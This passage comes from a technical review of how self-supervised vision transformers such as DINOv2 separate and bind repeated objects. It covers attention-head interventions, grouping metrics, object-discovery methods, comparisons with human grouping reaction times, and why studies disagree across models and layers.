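A request comes entirely from the patch's own query, since the fitted keys are the same for every image. By layer 10, the vector of a patch on A's leg must therefore already contain some estimate of where the rest of A is. Sabri and colleagues explain how the head uses this estimate but not how the earlier layers produce it. They plot the requests layer by layer for one photograph of two cows. The requests of both cows point to the border of the image in layers 2 to 4 and to different places in layers 6 to 11. This plot is only an illustration, because it uses head 2 of every layer, and heads with the same number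 in different layers have no special connection.

### Giving one person's patch another person's request

A request could predict the address without controlling it. To test for control, Sabri and colleagues took one source patch on a person A and one donor patch on a person B in each of the 215 photographs. They changed the source patch's query so that its request matched the donor's, using the smallest change that would do so:

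$$\Delta q = B^{+}(\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

Here $B$ is the matrix whose five rows are the fitted vectors other than $b_0$, and its pseudoinverse $B^{+}$ turns a change in the request into the shortest matching change in the query. This change was large, averaging 60% of the query's length. The control was five random changes of the same length that did not alter the request.

They measured the attention that the source patch gave to person B minus the attention it gave to person A. The difference was −0.50 before the edit. It could be −0.50 if, say, the patch gave 0.58 to A and 0.08 to B. After the request swap it was +0.22, against −0.49 under the control. It also rose smoothly with the size of the edit:

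| Size of the edit, relative to a full swap | Attention to B minus attention to A |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.21 |
| 0.75 | +0.03 |
| 1 | +0.22 |
| 1.5 | +0.42 |

The address moved 3.68 patches on average, close to the predicted 3.81, and the predicted direction was right in 213 of 215 photographs. When the researchers used the request from a different patch on person A, attention stayed on A (−0.41). So a new request redirects the head only if it comes from the other person.

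Changing five coefficients of a 64-dimensional query is enough to shift the head's attention to another person, but random changes of the same size are not enough. The comparison matters because changing a query usually changes attention. The random control is fairly mild, though, because it avoids the directions in which the average keys vary with position, and a random direction may have little effect on how the query matches any key. Copying everything in the donor's query except the five coefficients would be a harder test of whether they are what matters. The edit could also change how the query interacts with the content of the keys, so Sabri and colleagues don't claim that the quadratic map is the only cause of the shift.

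### Does the edit affect anything later?

The swap had only a small effect on later heads. The preference for A weakened from −0.36 to −0.25 in the selected head of layer 11 and from −0.28 to −0.24 in that of layer 12, so both heads still favoured A. Sabri and colleagues therefore claim only that the swap controls where the edited head attends, not that it controls an object identity carried by the whole network.

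The weak effect is to be expected, because the edit changed one patch in only one of the layer's twelve heads, and that patch's residual vector still contained everything the first nine layers had written into it. Later heads could use this information to find person A even if layer 10, head 2 normally contributes a lot. Editing every patch of A in all the heads that separate individuals would better show how much the network relies on those heads.

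The experiment doesn't show how the swap affects DINOv2's final output. Because that output is a set of feature vectors, checking whether the swap causes mistakes would require adding a task, such as outlining each person or counting them. Mistakes can't be assumed, because He and colleagues found that removing the heads that most favoured objects hurt their model hardly more than removing the heads that favoured them least.

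Vision-language models, which take an image and a text and reply in words, make such a test easier. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how the model Qwen2-VL-7B finds the colour of a named shape in an image of four coloured shapes. They averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many images to get a vector $D_{A \to B}$, and used it to exchange the position information of objects A and B:

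$$k'_A = k_A + D_{A \to B}, \qquad k'_B = k_B - D_{A \to B}$$

In layers 21 to 28, the exchange made the model name the other object's colour with an efficacy of 93% to 99%, depending on the pair of positions. It was far less effective in earlier layers. The exchange affects the same dot product as the request swap, but by changing the keys instead of the query. Unlike the request swap, it changed the model's answer.

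Position information also seems to explain some of the model's errors. When objects in a 4 by 4 grid shared colours and shapes, the model described the missing object correctly 59% of the time, compared with 79% when the objects were more distinct. Assouel and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the target's position with an average from the easier images, and accuracy rose to 70%.

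These results come from the language part of the model, which processes the image after the vision encoder. They show that a network can use location to select an object, but not that it uses the output of a head like DINOv2's. Each object also sat in its own grid cell, so the model could have used the cell's position without grouping any patches.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, report that the vision encoder is the main source of the spatial information vision-language models use, and that amplifying this information across all image tokens corrects errors on spatial questions about COCO photographs. They found the information in background tokens as well as object tokens. An encoder that represents the whole layout could produce this pattern, so it isn't specific evidence that each object's patches carry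 a separate address.

### Binding, or a pointer to a region?

An address is a place in the image, and Huang and colleagues treat location as one of an object's features. On their definition, no two objects can have exactly the same features, and location often distinguishes objects that are otherwise alike. The addresses of the two zebras would then be the feature that makes them two objects. One could still object that pointing to a place is different from representing an object. Binding would also require the other features to go with the right location, so that a scar on A's shoulder belongs to the zebra on the left.

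A head can help keep two objects apart by controlling which features mix. Suppose a red car and a blue car stand side by side, and a patch on the red car's wheel puts 0.6 of its attention on the red car and 0.1 on the blue one. If the values contain colour, the patch receives six times as much red as blue. Its vector then contains information about the car's colour, although the wheel itself is black.

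The same routing would do much less to distinguish two identical zebras. Each leg would attend to its own zebra's torso, but the two torsos have nearly the same content, so the head would add almost the same information to both legs unless the values also contain position. The head would keep the two objects' features from mixing without giving each object a label that later layers could use. The preprint compares values and residual vectors but doesn't report an AUC for the head's output, which would show how much of the separation remains.

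A location code also works poorly for objects that occupy the same region. A calf standing in front of its mother may have nearly the same centre as her, and a broad query for that region would match patches of either animal. Sabri and colleagues show examples in which the queries differ between touching or overlapping animals, but they caution that the head may not separate every such pair. They don't break down their scores by how much the objects overlap.

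Two patches can also share an address without belonging to the same object. Grass next to zebra A can read from the same region as A's legs, and the similarity maps do extend into the nearby background. This cannot lower the score on the matched test, which uses only patches on objects.

Position alone doesn't identify an object across video frames, because objects move. If two zebras trade places, each ends up where the other was. To recognize that the zebra on the right is the one that was on the left a moment ago, a model would need some way to keep track of its identity as its position changes. Sabri and colleagues suggest looking for such a mechanism in pretrained video models.

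In a still image, marking where each object is may be enough to keep two objects apart. Assouel and colleagues compare their position codes to the visual indexes that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed for human vision, which pick out objects without describing them, so that features can then be attached to each one. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in models that add a code for location to the internal representation of an object's name. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) trained vision-language models to write out the coordinates of objects as part of their answers, and report that this eliminated binding errors on the new tasks they trained for. Those models go through the objects one at a time, whereas the DINOv2 head computes the addresses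 of all patches at once.

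## Do the groups match whole objects and human judgements?

The groups only partly match whole objects and human judgements. When researchers cluster patches by where they attend in one DINOv2 head, the clusters separate repeated objects fairly well but include some background, so they outline the objects poorly. Comparisons with human judgements show moderate agreement, but they measure how similar the patches' features are, which is only indirect evidence about attention heads.

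### Scoring a grouping

A same-instance AUC judges patches two at a time, whereas a grouping has to divide up the whole image. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) compares the model's groups with the annotator's objects, using only patches that lie on objects. $M$ is the number of pairs of such patches, $T$ the number of pairs on one true object, $G$ the number of pairs in one model group, and $S$ the number of pairs that are together in both. A random grouping with the same group sizes would reach an $S$ of $TG/M$ on average, so the index subtracts this amount:

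$$\text{FG-ARI} = \frac{S - TG/M}{\frac{1}{2}(T+G) - TG/M}$$

If zebra A covers 20 patches and zebra B covers 10, $M$ is 435 and $T$ is 190 + 45 = 235. Four possible groupings score as follows:

| Grouping of the 30 zebra patches | $G$ | $S$ | FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group for each zebra | 235 | 235 | 1.00 |
| The same, with two patches of each zebra in the wrong group | 235 | 183 | 0.52 |
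| Each zebra split into two equal halves | 110 | 110 | 0.45 |
| One group for both zebras | 435 | 235 | 0.00 |

Merging the zebras into one group scores no better than chance, so FG-ARI is suitable for testing whether a model keeps individuals apart. But it excludes the background. If A's group also included 30 patches of grass, FG-ARI would stay at 1, while the group's intersection over union (IoU) with A would fall to 20/50, or 0.40.

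As before, mIoU averages this overlap over objects, but here each group can match only one object. The mean best overlap, mBO, matches each object to the group that overlaps it most, even if that group also matches another object. The instance version, mBO$_i$, uses individual objects, and the class version, mBO$_c$, first merges all objects of a category. If a single group exactly covers both zebras, mBO$_i$ is 0.50, mBO$_c$ is 1 and mIoU is 0.33.

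### Finding one object per image

The first methods for turning DINO's patches into objects located just one object per image. *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduced LOST, which takes the keys of the last layer, joined across all heads, and links two patches if the dot product of their keys is not negative. The method relies on the assumptions that an object's patches resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that the object is smaller than the background. The patch with the fewest links is therefore probably on the object. For example, if an image has 20 zebra patches and 176 grass patches, and each patch links to all patches of its own kind and no others, then each zebra patch has 20 links (counting itself) and each grass patch has 176.

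LOST starts from that patch and draws a box around the connected region of patches similar to it. According to *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (2023), a single starting patch tends to miss parts of the object, so before drawing the box, LOST adds similar patches that also have few links as extra starting points.

TokenCut, from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, also compares last-layer keys, but it divides all the patches at once. Two patches get a link of strength 1 if the cosine between their keys is at least 0.2, and a link close to 0 otherwise. TokenCut then looks for the two sets $P$ and $Q$ that minimise

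$$\mathrm{Ncut}(P,Q) = \frac{C(P,Q)}{C(P,V)} + \frac{C(P,Q)}{C(Q,V)}$$

$C(P,Q)$ is the total strength of the links between the two sets, and $C(P,V)$ is the total from $P$ to all patches. Dividing by the total strength of links to all patches discourages the method from cutting off a single patch just because that breaks few links. An eigenvector calculation gives an approximate solution, and TokenCut keeps one connected region from the set it takes to be the foreground.

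Neither method needs keys that distinguish two zebras. If all zebra patches had similar keys, both methods would put the two animals in the same set. Only the last step would separate them, because it keeps a single connected region, and it would fail if the animals touched.

The usual score, CorLoc, can miss this failure. It is the percentage of images in which the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with at least one true box. If object A's box covers 20 patches and object B's box covers 10 patches next to it, a single box around both counts as correct because its IoU with A's box is 20/30.

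### Choosing heads by similarity

LOST and TokenCut pool all the heads of the last layer. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, instead look for useful heads throughout the network. For every head, their method, Object-DINO, compares all patches by their queries, by their keys and by their values:

$$A_r = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\tilde{r}\,\tilde{r}^\top}{\tau}\right), \qquad r \in \{q, k, v\}$$

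The rows of $\tilde{r}$ are the patches' vectors, scaled to length 1, so the products are cosines. These maps differ from the head's attention weights, which compare queries with keys. They are also nearly flat, because with the chosen $\tau$ of 60, the largest weight in a row is at most 3.4% larger than the smallest ($e^{2/60} \approx 1.034$).

For each image, Object-DINO averages the three maps and sorts all heads into five clusters by how similar their maps are. It keeps the cluster that contains the most heads from the final layer. This requires no object labels, but it assumes the final layer is a good guide to which heads represent objects.

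On 4,000 COCO images, the chosen cluster often included heads from layers 8 to 10 of a 12-layer model (counting from 0), while four of the twelve final-layer heads were seldom in it. In a 24-layer model, the frequently chosen heads were also concentrated near the end. The selection rule itself favours late heads, so this concentration is weak evidence about where object information is strongest. The CorLoc scores are a better test:

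| Model and method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, [CLS] attention | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| DINO, LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| DINO, TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| DINOv2, TokenCut | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2, TokenCut with Object-DINO | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3, TokenCut | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, selected final-layer heads only | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
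| DINOv3, selected heads from all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

Most of the gain for DINOv3 comes from adding heads from earlier layers. Dropping some final-layer heads seems to help a little, but the version that drops them also averages query, key and value similarity instead of using key similarity alone, so part of that small gain may come from the queries and values.

Even the improved scores are less than half those Wang and colleagues reported for the original DINO. TokenCut may suit the newer models less well, just as LOST did poorly with DINOv2 before Darcet and colleagues added registers.

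In the example images, query and value similarity sometimes group background with the object, and key similarity misses part of a person. When Rawlekar and colleagues selected heads using only queries, keys or values, keys gave the highest CorLoc, followed by values and then queries, but the average of all three did better still. In *Objects as Addresses*, by contrast, queries separated individuals of one category better than values did. The two results are compatible because CorLoc measures whether a method finds any object, and the category information in values could help with that.

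Rawlekar and colleagues state that their method separates foreground from background but does not accurately separate individual objects. Giving the resulting map to the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5 as a second image still reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 26.2% to 18.4%.

### Clustering the patches of one head

*Objects as Addresses* tests grouping by individual more directly. It clusters all the patches of an image using the DINOv2 head that best separated individuals (layer 10, head 2). The clustering method, mean-shift, repeatedly moves each patch's vector to the average of the vectors within a fixed radius. Vectors that settle at the same point form a group.

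Suppose five patches have the values 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11. With a radius of 2, the first three settle at 5 and the other two at 10.5, which makes two groups. With a radius of 5, all five settle at 7.2 and form one group. Mean-shift therefore doesn't need the number of objects as an input, but its result depends on the radius. Sabri and colleagues chose a radius for each type of vector on 96 labelled VOC images and used the same radii for COCO.

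The test used all 1,587 COCO validation images that have two objects of the same category, each with at least four clearly labelled patches. The spatial request in the table is the five numbers describing which image region a patch's query favours.

| What is clustered | FG-ARI | mIoU | mBO$_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attention rows | 0.649 | 0.403 | 0.436 |
| Spatial requests | 0.615 | 0.429 | 0.451 |
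| Final features and patch coordinates | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.403 |
| Patch coordinates only | 0.325 | 0.229 | 0.251 |
| Final features | 0.289 | 0.317 | 0.356 |
| SPOT (no mean-shift) | 0.356 | 0.288 | 0.350 |

Only the first row uses attention weights. The spatial requests come from the same head's queries, so they are also evidence about that head. The final features combine the output of the whole network. They separate repeated objects less well than patch coordinates alone, probably because they emphasise category. Adding coordinates to these features helps, but they still score far below the single head, so access to position doesn't fully explain the head's advantage.

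Requests score higher than final features in seven of the eight models tested, including MAE (0.617 against 0.177) and DINOv3 (0.585 against 0.380). The exception is the supervised model, where they score slightly lower (0.233 against 0.252).

SPOT is a model trained on COCO to divide an image among seven vectors called slots, each meant to represent an object. It scores 0.356, much lower than the DINOv2 head, but the comparison is uneven because SPOT uses features from the original DINO. Requests from the original DINO reach 0.398, so most of the head's lead over SPOT comes from using DINOv2. Sabri and colleagues also needed labelled images to choose the head and the radius.

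### Separating objects and outlining them

The ranking changes on ordinary photographs. Sabri and colleagues repeated the comparison with SPOT's own evaluation code, which scores masks at a finer resolution:

| Images | Method | FG-ARI | mIoU | mBO$_i$ | mBO$_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,587 with repeated objects | Spatial requests | 0.548 | 0.307 | 0.322 | 0.302 |
| 1,587 with repeated objects | SPOT | 0.336 | 0.222 | 0.266 | 0.441 |
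| All 5,000 COCO validation images | Spatial requests | 0.410 | 0.291 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| All 5,000 COCO validation images | SPOT | 0.368 | 0.328 | 0.349 | 0.448 |

On the full set, SPOT produces better masks, but requests still separate individual objects slightly better. On repeated objects, SPOT has a high mBO$_c$ and a low mBO$_i$, as we would expect if a slot often covers several objects of one category.

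To separate two zebras, a head only has to put their patches in different groups, but to outline them it must also keep the grass out of both groups. The DINOv2 head can separate the zebras without outlining them, because grass patches near zebra A can attend to the same region as A's own patches. A model that cut both animals out of the background perfectly, but as one shape, would exclude the grass without separating the zebras.

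Whole attention rows show a milder version of this trade-off, separating individuals better than requests do but producing slightly worse masks. Sabri and colleagues report that background patches form their own groups and that object boundaries remain imperfect. This head's output would therefore need another source of information about the foreground before it could replace a segmentation model.

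### Two dots on a photograph

Object masks record only where an annotator drew the boundary, but reaction times can also show how easily people see two points as parts of one object. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues asked 72 students to judge whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object.

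One dot was at the centre of the image, where participants had to keep their eyes. The other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, on the same object or a different one. The researchers made these four versions of each of 255 COCO images, which gives 1,020 trials, but each participant saw each image only once. They matched the distances between the dots across same-object and different-object trials.

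Participants answered correctly about 90% of the time. They answered faster when both dots were on one object, and fastest when the dots were also close together. When the dots were on different objects, distance made little difference. This pattern fits the idea that human attention spreads gradually through an object from the first dot. Participants also took longer when the dots lay on parts with different textures, or when the image showed several objects of the same category.

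### Spreading through similar patches

Adeli and colleagues (2023) predicted the reaction times with an algorithm that grows a region from the central dot. It compares patches by the dot product of their last-layer queries, keys or values, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Patches whose similarity to the central patch exceeds a threshold join the region if they are connected to it. The algorithm then averages the similarity maps of all patches in the region, lowers the threshold and repeats. The predicted reaction time is the number of steps the region takes to reach the second dot, or 21 if it doesn't get there within 20 steps.

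For DINOv2-Base, queries gave the best results:

| Similarity of | AUC, object against the rest of the image | Rank correlation with reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.877 | 0.252 |
| Keys | 0.870 | 0.238 |
| Values | 0.770 | 0.213 |

The AUC of 0.877 measures how well similarity to the patch at the second dot separates that patch's object from everything outside it. Most of that area is usually background, and the test doesn't match distances, so this score isn't comparable with the offset-matched scores for separating two zebras.

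The correlations with reaction times are low, though about twice those of the two convolutional networks tested (0.103 and 0.116). The algorithm correctly predicted faster answers for dots on one object and a distance effect within objects. But it also predicted a distance effect for dots on different objects, which people didn't show. The algorithm never uses the model's attention weights, despite the word "attention" in the paper's title. It compares queries with queries, for example, and spreads through the image after the network has finished, so its success doesn't show that any head spreads information this way.

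### Human reaction times and nine models

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replaced the spreading algorithm with a small trained network. The number of participants, their ages, the images and the trial counts match those of the earlier study, so the two papers appear to use the same human data.

The network receives the last-layer features of the patches under the two dots. The researchers first trained it on about 30,000 new dot pairs to answer "same" or "different". They then trained another version on the human reaction times and tested it on trials left out of training. The correlations below are for the second version:

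| Model | Correct answers (%) | Correlation with reaction times | Divided by 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, transformer | 91.9 | 0.348 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2, transformer | 89.0 | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3, convolutional | 86.7 | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE, transformer | 80.7 | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| DINO, transformer | 76.5 | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer, larger dataset | 72.2 | 0.247 | 0.59 |
| Supervised transformer, ImageNet-1K | 70.6 | 0.249 | 0.59 |
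| Supervised convolutional, larger dataset | 67.4 | 0.235 | 0.56 |
| Supervised convolutional, ImageNet-1K | 60.0 | 0.197 | 0.47 |

DINOv3's features give about as many correct answers as people do. They also predict people's reaction times within each of the four conditions (correlations of 0.32 to 0.43), so the agreement doesn't come only from the difference between "same" and "different" trials or between close and far dots.

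The last column overstates the agreement. The 0.42 is the correlation between the average reaction times of two random halves of the participants, and both halves contain noise. A perfect prediction of the true averages would have no noise, so under standard assumptions it would correlate with either half at about $\sqrt{0.42}$, or 0.65. DINOv3's correlation of 0.348 is about 54% of that.

Adeli and colleagues also measured how well feature similarity to the central patch separates its object from the rest of the image, expressed as an AUC. Across the nine models, this AUC had a rank correlation of 0.950 with agreement with people. The models come from a few families and differ in many ways, so the correlation can't show which difference matters. To test the similarities directly, the researchers retrained the last block of each of the four supervised models so that the cosine similarities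 between its patches (the Gram matrix) matched those of DINOv3. In the last column's units, agreement rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70 in the two transformers. Training them to match DINOv3's [CLS] token instead brought no improvement.

This is good evidence that the pattern of similarity between patches affects how well a model predicts human grouping. The copied similarities reflect category, colour and position as well as object membership, so the evidence doesn't show that object membership in particular is responsible. It also doesn't show that attention in particular is responsible, because the convolutional DINOv3 model, which learned from a DINOv3 transformer but has no attention heads, predicts reaction times nearly as well as the DINOv2 transformer.

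The only analysis by head also uses features rather than attention weights. Adeli and colleagues found that all 12 heads in the last layer of DINOv3 separate the central object from the rest of the image about equally well. Rawlekar and colleagues judged that four heads in the same layer represent objects poorly. Neither analysis tests whether a head separates two objects of the same category, such as two zebras. The two-dot trials could test this if the second dot were on another object of the same category and each head's attention rows at the two dots were used to predict people's answers.

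## Why do studies disagree about which models and layers bind objects?

Studies rank models differently mainly because they test different pairs of patches and take measurements from different parts of the network. The disagreement about layers is smaller than it looks, since several of the studies measure different things. However, the masked autoencoder (MAE) ranks last in two studies and first in two others, and this conflict is still unexplained.

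Researchers compared training methods before they studied binding. *Teaching Matters* (2023) compares supervised models, CLIP, DINO and MAE, among others. It starts from the observation that the transformer architecture imposes little structure on what a model learns. If that is right, differences in training could produce real differences in binding, which researchers need to separate from differences between the tests.

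### The same training methods in four tests

| | Li and colleagues | Singal | Tartaglini and Lepori | Sabri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ADE20K photographs | COCO photographs | Drawings of two identical blobs | Pascal VOC photographs |
| Different-object pairs | Any two patches, including background | Two objects of any category | One patch on each blob | Two objects of one category, offset-matched |
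| Readout | Trained probe, best layer | Trained probe, one layer | Trained probe, best layer | Attention weights of one head |
| Model size | Large | Large | Base | Base |
| Baseline | 72.6% | AUC 0.5 | 50.1% | AUC 0.5 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.54 | 99.0% | 0.812 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.85 | 91.3% | 0.779 |
| Supervised | 84.2% | – | 95.5% | 0.648 |
| DINO | – | – | 91.2% | 0.627 |
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | – | 98.7% | 0.795 |
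| DINOv3 | – | Similar to CLIP | – | 0.810 |
| SigLIP | – | – | – | 0.737 |

Only the rankings can be compared across columns, not the scores. Leaving MAE aside, both accuracy columns rank DINOv2 first, the supervised model second and CLIP third. In the single-head test, CLIP beats the supervised model by a wide margin. MAE's performance varies far more between tests. On ADE20K, its probe removes only 14% of the errors made by always answering "different", compared with 64% for DINOv2. On the blobs, MAE's probe removes 98%.

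Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model binds objects better than another. Li and colleagues got 88.8% with the giant DINOv2 and 90.2% with the smaller Large version, a gap too small to show that increasing model size harms binding. MAE beats DINOv3 by only 0.002 in the single-head test, and the two tie at 0.765 on COCO.

### Why is MAE both last and first?

The difference between residual vectors and single heads can't explain the disagreement. Tartaglini and Lepori trained the same kind of quadratic probe on residual vectors as Li and colleagues, but MAE ranked first. Sabri and colleagues also compared residual vectors directly, using cosine similarity, and MAE scored 0.621 on VOC against 0.563 for DINOv2.

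The difference between photographs and drawings doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because MAE's best head scores 0.765 on COCO photographs, where Singal's probe scored 0.54. Even the plain cosine similarity between MAE's residual vectors reaches 0.610 on COCO, on pairs without category or distance cues. Singal's probe was trained and had easier pairs, so it should have scored higher than that.

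There is more support for the explanation that category helps in some studies and not others. Hardly any of the ADE20K pairs join two objects of the same category, so a model can do very well there by recognising categories. MAE learns by filling in missing pixels, which trains it to group patches by category less than captions or class labels would. It does badly in the two studies where recognising categories helps and well in the two where it doesn't. The difference in training could explain why MAE ranks below the other models in the first two columns.

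But it can't explain a score close to chance. Even on COCO pairs from a single category, short distance alone gives an AUC of 0.79. MAE's vectors seem to let a probe use distance, at least in the Base model, where the probe still reached 87.3% on the scrambled blobs. A probe that could separate near pairs from far ones should therefore have scored well above 0.54, even without any category information.

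That leaves four explanations, all of them conjecture.

Singal used one layer and one probe per model and calls the comparison a targeted check. A poor choice of layer could have lowered MAE's score in that comparison, but it can't explain the ADE20K result, because Li and colleagues tried every layer.

Model size could explain the disagreement about MAE, since both poor results come from MAE-Large and both good ones from MAE-Base. However, no study tested both sizes of MAE, and size made little difference in DINOv2, whose four versions scored between 86.7% and 90.2%.

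**Cropping** may have inflated DINOv2's lead over MAE, CLIP and the supervised model. DINOv2 received each ADE20K image whole. For the other three, Li and colleagues enlarged the image until its patches covered the same areas as DINOv2's, then cut it into regions of the size each model normally takes. MAE's regions are 14 by 14 patches from a grid of 37 by 37. If the regions lie side by side, only about one random pair of patches in eight has both patches in the same region. Patches in different regions can't exchange information, and two patches at the same place in different regions get the same position embedding, which would hurt any model that separates objects by position. CLIP and the supervised model also worked from crops and did clearly better than MAE, so cropping could explain MAE's lower score only if it hurt MAE more than it hurt them.

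Software differences might explain some of the disagreement about MAE. Li and colleagues list their MAE model by its Hugging Face name, while Sabri and colleagues used a different library, timm. On the Hugging Face forum, MMing (2022) reported that the library's MAE class gave different outputs for the same image, even in evaluation mode, until the share of hidden patches was set to 0. MMing compared averages over all patches, which wouldn't show whether the patches also came back in a different order. Researchers could overlook a changed order more easily than missing patches, and the probe would then learn from labels that belong to other patches. It could still score slightly above 72.6% by recognising images that one large object fills. Singal balanced the training pairs within each image, which removes most of that shortcut, and the score there was near chance. These results are consistent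 with reordered patches, but there is no evidence that Li and colleagues or Singal had this problem, and Singal doesn't name the software.

The software explanation is the easiest to check, by running one image through the model twice and comparing the outputs patch by patch. Settling the rest would require training the same probe at every layer of MAE-Base and MAE-Large, on uncropped images, once with the ADE20K pairs and once with offset-matched pairs from one category. If MAE-Large did well on the matched pairs and poorly on the ADE20K pairs, category would be the main cause. If it did poorly on both while MAE-Base did well, size would be the cause.

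### Supervised models and CLIP

The supervised model also changes rank, though the change is smaller. It scores slightly above CLIP on ADE20K but far below it in the single-head test (0.648 versus 0.779). Training on class labels should teach a model which patches show a zebra but not which zebra they show, so it should do better on pairs where knowing the category helps.

The blobs complicate this explanation. The two blobs are identical and have no category, yet the supervised model scores 95.5% against CLIP's 91.3%. Its residual vectors must therefore contain something that distinguishes two identical shapes, even if only their positions. A trained probe can combine that information from all 768 components, whereas the single-head test takes each head as it is. Sabri and colleagues report that no head stands out in the supervised model, so the model may contain information about individual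 objects that no head uses much.

Nobody has yet trained a probe on the offset-matched, same-category pairs. If a probe scored high on these pairs and the best head scored low, that would support this reading. Low scores for both would mean that the blobs are just much easier than photographs.

### The original DINO

DINO's best score from any head is only 0.627 for attention weights and 0.644 for query similarity, and its query similarity score is the lowest of the eight models tested. Its well-known attention maps are consistent with these low scores because they show the attention of the [CLS] token and only separate foreground from background. Huang and colleagues also recovered much less binding information from [CLS] than from the patches, so [CLS] is a poor guide to the patches.

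TokenCut finds objects far more often with DINO's features than with DINOv2's, although DINOv2 is much better at telling individual objects apart. Ranking models by how well they find objects therefore doesn't show how they rank on binding.

It is less clear why DINO is weak at separating individual objects. The amount of training data can't explain it, because DINO and MAE learned from the same number of images but scored at opposite ends of the single-head test. Lepori and colleagues had suspected that the amount of training data caused the differences between their own models.

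Another possible explanation is that some models are trained on a task that involves individual patches. MAE has such a task, and DINOv2 adds one to DINO's. CLIP and SigLIP have none but still reach 0.779 and 0.737, so it can't be necessary, though it might help. Training DINO with and without the masked-patch task, on the same images and for the same length of time, would show whether it does.

### Early layers or late layers?

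The studies number layers differently. Sabri and colleagues count from 1, and Lepori and colleagues count from 0. Li and colleagues also seem to count from 0, because their layer 18 is at a relative depth of 0.78, which is 18/23. On a common count, the results are:

| What peaks | Model | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Within-object attention (Lepori and colleagues) | CLIP-Base and DINOv2-Base, trained further | 4th of 12 |
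| Continuity heads (Tartaglini and Lepori) | Seven Base-size models | Mostly 1st to 4th of 12 |
| Probe accuracy (Li and colleagues) | DINOv2-Base | 10th of 12 |
| | DINOv2-Large | 19th of 24 |
| | CLIP-Large | 16th of 24 |
| | Supervised, Large | 10th of 24 |
| | MAE-Large | 4th of 24 |
| Best head for same-category individuals (Sabri and colleagues) | DINO | 7th of 12 |
| | CLIP-Base | 9th of 12 |
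| | DINOv2-Base and DINOv3-Base | 10th of 12 |
| | MAE-Base | 12th of 12 |
| | DINOv2-Large | 22nd of 24 |

For DINOv2-Base, the probe is most accurate in the tenth layer, which also contains the best head. This agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence, because category information helps on the probe's pairs but not on the head's. Li and colleagues note that accuracy in CLIP and the supervised model stays about the same from layer to layer, so the position of the peak in those models could easily be noise.

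The early peak in within-object attention is compatible with the late heads, because the first measure depends on how much attention stays on the object and the second on how patches rank by the attention they receive. Suppose two zebras cover equally many patches, and a patch of zebra A puts 0.95 of its attention on the background, 0.04 on A and 0.01 on B. The within-object share is only 0.04, but the average patch of A still gets four times as much attention as the average patch of B. Something like this may happen in CLIP. Lepori and colleagues found nearly all attention from objects going to the background after the seventh layer, yet CLIP's best head for separating individuals is in the ninth. The further training on same-or-different judgements could also have moved the peak. Computing both measures for every head of one unmodified CLIP, on the same matched photographs, would distinguish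 these explanations.

Continuity heads instead measure whether an outline continues into the next patch. The two sets of trained probes, however, do differ in where accuracy peaks. On blobs, it peaks around the fifth layer in CLIP-Base and around the second or third in the supervised models. On photographs, it peaks much later in DINOv2. A plausible but untested explanation is that a probe can separate blobs by nearness and outline, which early layers can provide, while on photographs category also helps, and category takes more layers to work out. If so, a probe trained on photographs with category and distance matched should peak earlier than the ADE20K probe.

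### Do late layers merge identical objects?

The studies disagree most about depth when the objects are identical. From the middle of DINOv2-Large onwards, the probe increasingly treats two identical cars as one object. But heads in the tenth of 12 layers still distinguish identical zebras in both DINOv2-Base and DINOv3-Base. In DINOv3, moving one zebra shifted its attention address by 4.61 patches and the other zebra's by 1.22.

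Model size doesn't easily explain the disagreement. Sabri and colleagues also found a head in the 22nd layer of DINOv2-Large whose spatial requests separate different body parts of two people with an AUC of 0.955. They don't report the identical-zebra test for this model, so the head may depend partly on how the two people differ in appearance.

The layer at which position information fades could explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that patch coordinates become harder to recover at layer 21, which is the 22nd layer if they count from 0. A head in the 22nd layer computes its queries from the output of the 21st, so it would still have the more precise positions, which the last layers could then lose. The final features of DINOv2-Base also separate repeated objects poorly, which agrees with the probe's result in the last layers.

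This doesn't explain why merging starts so much earlier. The probe's training more likely does, because very few of its training pairs came from two objects of the same category. As the vectors gain category information, a probe trained this way would increasingly link the two cars, even if the vectors still distinguished them. If so, the early merging is an error of the probe, and the model itself merges the cars only later.

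One could test this by retraining the probe at each layer of DINOv2-Large on offset-matched pairs from one category, then applying it to the identical cars. If the probe then separated the cars until about the 22nd layer, the original training pairs would have caused the early merging. If it still merged them from the middle of the network onward, the heads that separate individuals after that point would have to be using information that the probe can't extract.

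### DINOv2 and DINOv3

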